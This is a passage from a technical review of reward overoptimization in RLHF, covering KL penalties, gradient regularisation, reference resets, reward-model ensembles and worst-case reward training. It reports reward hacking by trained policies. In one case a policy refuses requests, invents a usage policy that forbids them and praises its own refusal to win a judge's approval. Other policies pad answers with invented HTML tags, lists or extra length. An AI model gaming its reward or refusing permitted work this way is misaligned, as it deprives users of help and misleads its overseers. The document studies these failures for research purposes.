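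Two groups have since repeated the design with newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. The final policy beat human-written summaries 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% before reinforcement learning. At that β, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats is only one point of reward, so it did little to prevent the policy from diverging that far.

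Ono and colleagues also tested a new method of their own, which gives less weight to responses that a small change to the reward model would switch from above average to below average, or the reverse. With the same β = 0.01, it reached a win rate of 60.0% and ended with a higher gold reward than plain training had at its peak, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched it. At β = 0.001, however, the gold reward collapsed with or without the new method, and the researchers concluded that some KL penalty remains useful.

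In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against those judges. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from them while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

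The way GRPO normalizes rewards may have weakened the penalty in those runs. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The coefficient β therefore sets how many standard deviations of reward offset one nat of KL divergence. As a policy's scores cluster near the maximum, the standard deviation shrinks, so a smaller gain in reward is enough to offset each nat.

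### Gradient regularisation as a rival

If the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, a method that steers the policy toward responses the reward model scores accurately might do better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a reward model whose score jumps sharply between two similar responses must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a narrow peak in the score is therefore probably exploiting an error.

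Gradient regularisation, which needs no reference policy, steers training toward flatter peaks by penalising the squared length of the objective's gradient. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to shorten the gradient.

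The supporting theory assumes that responses lie in a continuous space and that the policy is Gaussian, but neither holds for a language model. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour a flat but wrong peak.

They compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final responses against reference answers. The trained models won at these rates, in percent:

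| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

All these runs, including those without regularisation, used early stopping based on the win rate during training. The KL penalty's 8.6-point lead at 3B is therefore a gain over early stopping alone, contrary to the earlier finding. Part of the lead may come from tuning, since the researchers kept the better of two penalty strengths at that size, while the unregularised run had no penalty strength to tune.

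Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at every model size. At 1.5B, the KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across three runs of the full pipeline, but gradient regularisation led by about two or three points each time. The 0.5B and 3B results come from a single pipeline run each, so the 6.4-point lead at 3B is less certain than it looks.

A second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The reward came either from such a program or from a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which saw the correct answer and rated the response from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. Accuracy after training, in percent, was:

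| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence for the penalty in these experiments. Training the 1.5B model against the language-model judge destroyed its ability to give correct answers when there was no penalty, but raised its accuracy by 18 points when the penalty was applied. The penalty's advantage over early stopping is probably smaller than it looks in the table. In the unregularised 0.5B run, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, so stopping sooner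 would have avoided some of the loss.

When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by about eight percentage points and made almost no difference at 1.5B. One would expect protection against reward error to reduce accuracy when there is little error to guard against. However, the loss must have come from how training proceeded under the penalty, not from the penalised optimum. A correct answer earned a reward of up to two and β was 0.05, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(2/0.05) = e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. That policy would almost always solve a training problem that the reference model solved once in a million attempts.

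The GSM8K comparison between the two regularisers is not entirely even. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either one, and they used a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation than for the KL penalty. The three-seed averages at 0.5B vary by only one to three points, but the 1.5B results come from single runs.

A penalty can also protect qualities that the reward leaves out, as it did with the sentiment classifier of Ziegler and colleagues. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a model rewarded for avoiding false statements, which a checker identified using retrieved documents. At β = 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which contain few errors. The checker judged those answers correctly, but the reward did not include informativeness, so preserving it was left to the penalty.

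### Resetting the reference policy

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but change the policy it refers to. After every few hundred training steps, the developer makes the current policy the new reference and continues. In theory this only weakens the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, the second round reweights the first round's policy by exp(r̂/β), and after k rounds the result is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k·r̂(y)/β).

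This is the tilted reference policy for a coefficient of β/k. In the three-response example, a second round at β = 2 gives the optimum for β = 1, which has a lower mean true reward than the optimum for β = 2. On this theory, resetting the reference policy should cause overoptimization just as a weaker penalty does.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarization task with a gold reward model. For each method they tuned the penalty strength, then measured how often the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries:

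| Model | Fixed reference (%) | Reference resets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

With Pythia 1B, none of the fixed β values tested matched the resets. In theory, five rounds at β = 0.3 are equivalent to a fixed penalty of 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same optimum as resets would. This did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

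The training path must therefore affect which responses the policy learns, even among runs with the same theoretical optimum. After each reset, the gradient norm rose for a while, then fell as the proxy reward levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell at the same time, so each round ended in a region where the reward model was more accurate. The researchers argue that a new reference keeps the policy in the good region found in the last round, which a weaker penalty toward the original reference cannot do. PPO also limits each update relative to a recent policy, so a similar effect might explain why this limit led to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty in the 2022 experiments, though nobody has tested this.

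Resets do not always help. On AlpacaFarm they did worse than an ordinary KL penalty at 1.5B and 3B parameters, and they made little difference when added to DPO. They also require many more training steps.

Ono and colleagues used the same base model (Pythia 1B), task and gold reward model as Ackermann and colleagues. Ono's plain training with β = 0.01 had a win rate of 21.0%, while Ackermann's fixed-reference training reached 62.2% with β chosen from values between 0.03 and 0.08. The two groups trained differently in other respects, so the coefficient may not explain the whole gap. Still, training with an ordinary penalty of a suitable size reached about the same win rate as Ono's method did with a weak penalty.

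### Keeping the reference policy's mistakes

A penalty strong enough to prevent harmful changes can also prevent useful ones. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters to answer 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the answer checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

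The correct answer and the accepted wrong answer both earn one point, so the policy that maximises the penalised reward keeps the wrong answer's share of rewarded responses at its starting value, 12.8%, for every β. After training without a penalty, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and averaged 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems.

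The difference arises because all the problems share one set of weights. When a wrong answer is rejected on one problem, training lowers its probability on the others too. Training on the other 63 problems therefore works against an answer accepted on only one, while no problem works against an answer accepted on all of them. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network. The derivation of the tilted policy cannot capture this interaction between prompts because it lets each prompt have any distribution.

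When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without the penalty reduced the share of wrong answers and reached 97.8% accuracy. With β at 0.3, the wrong answers kept their original share and accuracy was 82.1%. Unlike on GSM8K, the optimum itself limits accuracy here. If 12.8% of rewarded answers are wrong on the average problem, accuracy cannot exceed about 87%, however successful the training. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference policy has a better mix of right and wrong rewarded answers than training would reach without the penalty. Their network is tiny, and they deliberately taught it the wrong answers during supervised training. They have not shown how often this effect occurs in real language models.

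### What the runs say about the duality

Experiments can show whether the guarantee helps identify policies with a high true reward, but they cannot refute the equality between the penalty and the worst case over the perturbation set. That equality holds even for a policy from a run that stopped early or never found its optimum.

The early-stopping result allows a fairly direct check of the lower bound on true reward. At equal divergence, Gao and colleagues' penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones, so the lower bound on their true reward was also higher. Their gold scores were the same, however, so the higher bound did not correspond to a better policy.

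Experiments with reference resets support the same conclusion. Five rounds at β = 0.3, with the reference policy reset between rounds, have the same optimum as a single round at β = 0.06 against the original reference. The perturbation set for 0.06 covers fewer errors than the one for 0.3. The five rounds still produced higher gold reward than a fixed penalty of 0.06, so protection against that set does not by itself determine true reward. The advantage depends on the course of training, which the duality does not describe.

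The AlpacaFarm and GSM8K results fit the robust reading better, because the penalty helped most when the reward was easiest to exploit. But gradient regularisation showed the same tendency more strongly. In the three AlpacaFarm pipelines at 1.5B, its advantage over the KL penalty was largest with the least accurate reward model. Protection against weak rewards is therefore not specific to the KL perturbation set, so observing it is only modest evidence that the set describes the errors well.

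### When the gold standard is wrong

These comparisons assume that the gold score is the truth. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, because their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case a proxy would match a gold model's judgements better than people's.

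Liu and colleagues found a failure of this kind after training smaller judges to reason before scoring. The policies trained against these judges at first seemed to avoid reward hacking, because their gold scores kept rising. But a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold judge still scored these responses highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

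GPT-4.1, a different judge, made the same mistake. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, it preferred this policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Like most runs in that study, this policy's training run used no KL penalty.

The same weakness could affect the AlpacaFarm win rates, because GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts. A policy that learned to exploit GPT-4.1 Nano's biases would score well in both training and evaluation. The accuracy figures for GSM8K and the multiplication problems do not have this weakness, because they count correct answers. They include both the largest gain from the penalty, with the GSM8K judge, and the clearest decline, on the multiplication problems.

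## Reward-model ensembles and pessimistic scores

The size of a KL penalty depends on β and the trained and reference policies, so it is the same whether the reward model scores a response accurately or badly. A reward-model ensemble, several reward models trained for the same task, gives the developer some evidence about which scores are wrong. The members usually agree on responses like those that labelers compared, because the same comparisons constrain all of them. On unfamiliar responses, the members extrapolate differently, so their scores diverge. If two members differ by six points on how much better one response is than another, at least one is wrong by three points or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because every member may be making the same mistake.

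A pessimistic ensemble makes large cuts to a response's score when its reward models disagree about that response, whereas the perturbation set behind the KL penalty allows large cuts to the scores of responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three replacements for the single score r̂. If k members give a response the scores r₁, …, r_k, the replacements are

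mean: μ̂ = (1/k) Σ r_i

minimum: min r_i

variance-penalised mean: μ̂ − λ·(1/k) Σ (r_i − μ̂)²,

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Coste and colleagues call the minimum rule worst-case optimization and the variance rule uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Suppose ten reward models score the responses in the three-response example. All ten score A and B correctly, at 0 and 1, but eight give C a score of 3 and only two give it its true reward, −3. C's mean score is then 1.8, its minimum is −3, and the variance is 5.76, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives −1.08. At β = 0.5, training on one of the eight mistaken models gives C a probability of 0.587 and the policy a mean true reward of −1.45. Training on the ensemble mean lowers C's probability to 0.114 and raises the mean true reward to 0.33. With the minimum, C's probability is close to zero and the mean true reward is 0.75,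 the same as with perfect scores. The variance rule gives practically the same result.

Pessimism lowers the average true reward when the majority is right. If C's true reward were 3, training on that score would give an average reward of 2.07, while the minimum rule would still give 0.75.

The mean is not a pessimistic rule, since one member that overrates a response by 10 points still raises a five-member ensemble's mean score by 2. The minimum does not exceed the true reward if at least one member does not overrate the response. But the minimum and the variance penalty affect the optimal policy only when members disagree more about some responses to a prompt than about others, because lowering every response's score by the same amount would not change the policy.

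Taking the minimum also requires the members to share a zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't set one, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 20 points below the others', its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble reduces to a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

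### A controlled test

Coste and colleagues reused the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a seven-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm. The supervised model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In a second version of the dataset, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to approximate how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

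With ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 gave a final gold score about 30% higher than with the average single reward model. With flipped labels, the advantage was about 75%. These percentages depend on the conventional choice of zero for the gold score, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The minimum and variance rules led to no overoptimization, while the mean avoided it only with clean labels.

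The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, a penalty twenty times as strong, to get the same stability, and this lowered gold reward considerably. With flipped labels, both pessimistic rules matched or beat the single model at every coefficient tested, so the ensemble's gain was not just the effect of a stronger penalty.

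Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With clean labels, the variance of their scores almost tripled when the policy optimised the mean. With flipped labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. A policy trained on the mean evidently drifts toward responses on which the members disagree, as one would expect if disagreement marks errors that a policy can exploit.

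The rules needed little tuning. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and ensembles of four or five members did about equally well, somewhat better than ensembles of three. The gains also persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. But the labels were flipped at random, so the errors favoured no particular kind of response. Human labellers make consistent mistakes, such as the preference for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues found, and every member of an ensemble can learn the same mistakes.

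### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and asked how different an ensemble's reward models need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "finetune" ensemble combines five reward models that share a pretrained model, and a "pretrain" ensemble combines five that each come from a different pretrained model.

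The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences between them appeared under optimisation. When two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not. On average, a model scored its own pick 2.21 points above an average sample. Other models scored that pick 1.96 points above average if they shared the first model's pretraining, and 1.68 if they did not. Reward models that share a pretrained model therefore miss part of each other's error.

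Using the mean rule to pick among 64 summaries, the pretrain ensemble beat the supervised model's summaries 90.0% of the time, as scored by a larger T5 reward model, compared with 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, median, minimum and mean minus standard deviation, and found the mean usually at or near the top. They considered the minimum inferior overall, although the more pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries with the smallest reward models.

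Their reinforcement learning runs show how an ensemble and a KL penalty work together. The table gives the judge's average score for a dialogue assistant trained against the smallest reward models, with the mean rule for both ensembles:

| β | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| 0.2 | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| 0.1 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.506 |
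| 0.05 | 1.028 | 1.503 | 1.750 |
| 0.025 | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference, so the choice of reward model makes little difference. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained with a single reward model is the first to drop sharply in score. Training with the pretrain ensemble allows a weaker penalty and reaches a higher peak score, but that score also falls when β is below 0.05. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the KL penalty and ensembles as complementary because the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors and an ensemble corrects only some of them.

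The judge in these runs was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have made the same errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data, to compare responses. PaLM 2's comparisons also favored the policies trained with ensembles, but they revealed more reward hacking than the first judge's scores had.

### Errors that every member shares

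Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that the ensembles had failed to catch. In the dialogue task, about half of the trained policy's responses were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch copied from the post. The preference data leaned slightly toward longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified both tendencies. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble rewarded the change, so combining their scores did not reveal the exploit.

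A KL penalty gives little protection against an exploit as ordinary as writing lists. If the reference policy wrote lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% without otherwise changing its behavior would produce a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limitation in a formula. Suppose each of J members has an error with variance σ² across the responses to a prompt, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

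σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

This is the variance that J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would give. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance as much as 1.67 independent ones would, and no number of members reduces it more than two independent ones would. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their mean, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J when the members have no separate offsets for the prompt. Higher correlation lowers this disagreement but raises the error of the mean, so an ensemble can appear most certain when averaging its scores does little to reduce the error.

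They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Adding any function h of the response to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If all ten members gave C a score of 3, those scores would be equally consistent with a true reward of 3 and a true reward of −3.

Afrin and Shihab then bound how much the remaining error can inflate the score of a selected response. If a developer picks the best of K responses by the ensemble mean, and the mean's error is normally distributed with variance v, the chosen response's score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v log K) on average. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, the bound is 3.7 points for one reward model. Five members with an error correlation of 0.5 lower it to 2.9, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.6.

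### Deriving a pessimistic score

The aggregation rules began as heuristics. Hahami and colleagues obtain them from one formula by treating a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. The formula is the pessimistic value introduced earlier, −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)], the lowest that an adversary can reach by replacing p with another distribution Q at a cost of β KL(Q‖p). To derive it, let M = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/M, which is p tilted toward low rewards. Writing out the divergence of Q from Q\* gives

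E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = −β log M + β KL(Q‖Q\*).

The last term reaches its minimum of zero when Q = Q\*, which leaves −β log M.

The algebra is the same as for the tilted reference policy, with the sign of the reward reversed.

As β goes to infinity, the penalty prevents any change to p, and the score approaches the mean. When β is small, the lowest score dominates the average. With k members, that score contributes exp(−min/β)/k to M, so the pessimistic score lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β log k, and approaches the minimum as β goes to zero.

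The variance rule comes from a normal distribution. If the reward has mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic score is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is Coste and colleagues' rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the rule keeps only the first two terms of a series whose next term is the third central moment divided by 6β².

The shortcut can go badly wrong for an ensemble that splits into two camps. For the ten scores of C, eight of 3 and two of −3, the formulas give:

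| β | Exact pessimistic score | Gaussian shortcut | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.05 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −4.60 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −30.20 | 2.98 |

At β = 0.5 the adversary puts almost all the probability on the two low members. They make up a fifth of the ensemble, so this adds a penalty of β log 5, or 0.80, and the resulting score is −3 + 0.80 = −2.20. The shortcut gives −4.6, which is below every member's score, so no reweighting of the ten scores could produce it. That figure uses a variance of 6.4, with k − 1 in the denominator, as Hahami and colleagues do. Dividing by k gives −3.96, which is still too low. At β = 2 the shortcut's score is too high instead, because the two low scores lie further from the mean than the eight high ones.

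Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles. With five members, even the variance has a relative standard error of about 71%, and higher moments are harder to estimate. The exact formula tends to overstate the score when the sample is small. But the shortcut is safe only when the KL coefficient β is large relative to the spread of the members' scores, and β is typically small.

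The optimistic scores in the table are the effective rewards from the Bayesian reading, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which increase with uncertainty. At β = 0.5, C's effective reward is 2.89, only slightly below the 3 it would have if all ten members had scored it at 3.

Setting the adversary's coefficient equal to the KL coefficient β removes λ as a free parameter, but the two need not be equal, and the experiments of Coste and colleagues suggest how far apart they can be. With β = 0.01, equal coefficients would require λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which corresponds to an adversary's coefficient of 5. With five ensemble members and an adversary's coefficient of 0.01, the exact score would be within 0.016 of the minimum. Equal coefficients would then be nearly the same as the minimum rule, which worked for Coste and colleagues but not so well for Eisenstein and colleagues. Hahami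 and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody has yet shown that the exact formula trains better policies than the rules it explains.

### Mixing ordinary and worst-case rewards

A developer who finds the minimum too cautious can mix it with an ordinary estimate. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, maximise

w·E_π[r̂] + (1 − w)·min_i E_π[r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where w runs from 0 (pure worst case) to 1 (standard RLHF). The minimum stands outside the average, so in this objective the adversary must choose one member for all of the policy's responses. That is less pessimistic than taking the lowest score for each response separately.

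Their ensemble is a single reward model with five output heads on a shared network. Each head produces a mean and a standard deviation for the reward, and r̂ is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO for 800 steps at six values of w and tested it on public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99 points higher than with standard RLHF at w = 0.4 and 1.40 points higher at w = 0.6. After 800 steps, the leads were 2.42 and 2.03 points, partly because standard RLHF had lost accuracy on some tasks by then. Averaging the heads did better than taking the highest score and worse than taking the lowest, and it tended to cause a decline late in training.

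These benchmarks mostly measure abilities that the model had before RLHF, so the results show that the mixed objective does less damage, but they don't show directly that people would prefer the responses. A test with meaningless rewards suggests one reason for this. When each head returned a random number, training on the lowest of the five harmed the model less than training on one random number, and a constant reward harmed it least. The lowest of five standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number. Shrinking all rewards by a third has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising β by half, so some of the benefit may come from effectively strengthening the KL penalty.

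### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take five times the memory and computation of one, and pretraining each separately takes far more computation. A shared backbone reduces these demands by giving one network several small output heads. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three linear heads with three full reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, using the minimum rule for both. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score. The two versions reached similar gold scores, and the shared network needed one epoch of reward-model training instead of three. But all the members in this test came from the same pretrained model, so the result does not show that heads can replace the separately pretrained members that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

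A middle option is to give each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads.

Bayesian last-layer methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model by treating the weights of its final linear layer as normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ. A response with feature vector z then has a normally distributed reward with variance σ² = zᵀΣz, and the formula μ − σ²/(2β) is exact. The variance is large when z points in a direction that the training comparisons left poorly determined. It does not account for errors in the features themselves. If the network gives an empty but well-formatted answer the same features as a good one, both answers get the same variance.

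Weight averaging merges several trained reward models into one by averaging their parameters. This can make scores on unfamiliar responses more reliable, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. But, as Hahami and colleagues note, it returns only one score, so there is no disagreement between scores to penalise.

### Does disagreement track error?

Every pessimistic rule depends on the ensemble's members disagreeing more where their scores are less accurate. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving's 2022 study of language reward models found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its error. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein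 and colleagues support that explanation.

Recent tests are somewhat more favourable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranked reward predictions on three preference datasets by uncertainty and checked whether the least uncertain ones were the most accurate. Ensembles generally did better than random selection, as did dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. Neither method beat random selection consistently across datasets and measures.

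*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several of these methods by giving each score a confidence interval. A method does well if the intervals for two responses seldom overlap when it ranks the pair correctly and usually overlap when it ranks the pair wrongly. Performance depended most on the reward model's size and the model it started from. The paper recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, which most earlier work had not done. That may conflict with the need for diversity, since ensemble members that all start from one tuned model inherit its mistakes.

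Both of these comparisons use held-out preference data, but overoptimization takes a policy away from such data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of an ensemble during optimization. Several language models evaluated a policy's solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, and their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, much as had happened with one evaluator. The policy had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

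Measuring the relation between disagreement and error is also difficult because it requires the true reward. Researchers often use a stronger judge's scores instead, but Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in those scores looks like an error shared by every ensemble member, so the ensemble appears worse even though its disagreement hasn't changed. They propose scoring the same responses with two judges whose mistakes are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers and a separate language model. Neither judge's noise then affects the covariance between the errors measured against one judge and those measured against the other.

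## Training against a worst-case reward model

An ensemble reveals only the errors on which its members disagree. A more systematic kind of pessimism considers every reward function that fits the preference comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these. This is a game between a policy and an adversary, like the one behind the KL penalty, but here the preference data limit which reward functions the adversary can choose.

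### Rewards that fit the data

Let L(r) be the Bradley-Terry loss used in reward-model training, averaged over n comparisons, and let r̂ be the reward that minimises it. A confidence set contains every reward r for which

n·L(r) ≤ n·L(r̂) + c.

Since n·L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the labelers' choices, each reward in the set makes those choices at least e^(−c) times as likely as the best fit does.

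The set is narrower for types of response that labelers compared more often. Suppose they compare 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, and c = 2. A type that makes up half of the samples is compared with another type in about 5,000 pairs. If it wins about half of those, the set lets its score differ from the best fit by 0.06 points. A type with a reference probability of one in a thousand appears in about 20 pairs, and its score can differ by 0.9 points. A one-in-a-million type probably appears in none, so the data put no limit on its score. The KL penalty's perturbation set also allows larger errors on rarer types, but its limits don't depend on how many comparisons labelers make.

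Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proposed choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward over such a region. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the result, the chosen policy's shortfall relative to any other policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with a constant that depends on how well the data cover that other policy. The proof applies to linearly parameterised policies, which excludes language models. The method is also hard to run at scale, because each candidate policy requires its own search for the worst reward in the region.

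### Why the worst case needs a baseline

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and unless training accounts for this constant, it alone can determine which reward is the worst case. In the three-response example, suppose two rewards fit the comparisons equally well. The first gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 3. The second gives them 10, 11 and 7, which is the true reward plus 10. Every policy has a lower average score under the first reward, so the first is always the worst case. The policy trained against it always produces C, which has the lowest true reward.

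Subtracting the expected reward of a fixed baseline policy removes the constant. With the reference policy as the baseline, the objective becomes

max_π min_r { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] }.

The reference policy averages 0.32 under the first reward and 10.26 under the second, so always producing C now has a worst-case gain of 7 − 10.26 = −3.26. The best policy produces B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, with a gain of 0.70 under both rewards. Apart from the constant, the two rewards differ only in C's score. The best policy therefore keeps C at its reference probability, so that an error in C's score cancels when the reference policy's average is subtracted.

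A policy that copies the baseline has zero gain under every reward, so the best worst-case gain cannot be negative. The resulting policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline whenever the true reward is in the set.

### From the worst case to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turned this kind of problem into a loss that a developer can minimise directly. They replaced the strict limit on fit with a weight η and added a KL penalty. For a single prompt and a baseline policy π_base, their objective is

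max_π min_r { η·( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

If the adversary chooses a reward that fits the data poorly, L(r) rises and offsets some of the damage. A larger η gives the adversary more freedom.

The derivation exchanges the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary moves first. For a fixed reward r, the best policy is the tilted reference policy π_r, and its penalised value is β log Z_r. The adversary's problem becomes

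min_r { η·( β log Z_r − E_base[r] ) + L(r) }.

Next comes the substitution behind DPO, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r. The baseline's expected reward then contains a term β log Z_r, which cancels the one outside it. Dropping a constant that involves only π_base and π_ref leaves

ηβ·E_base[−log π_r(y)] + L( β log(π_r/π_ref) ).

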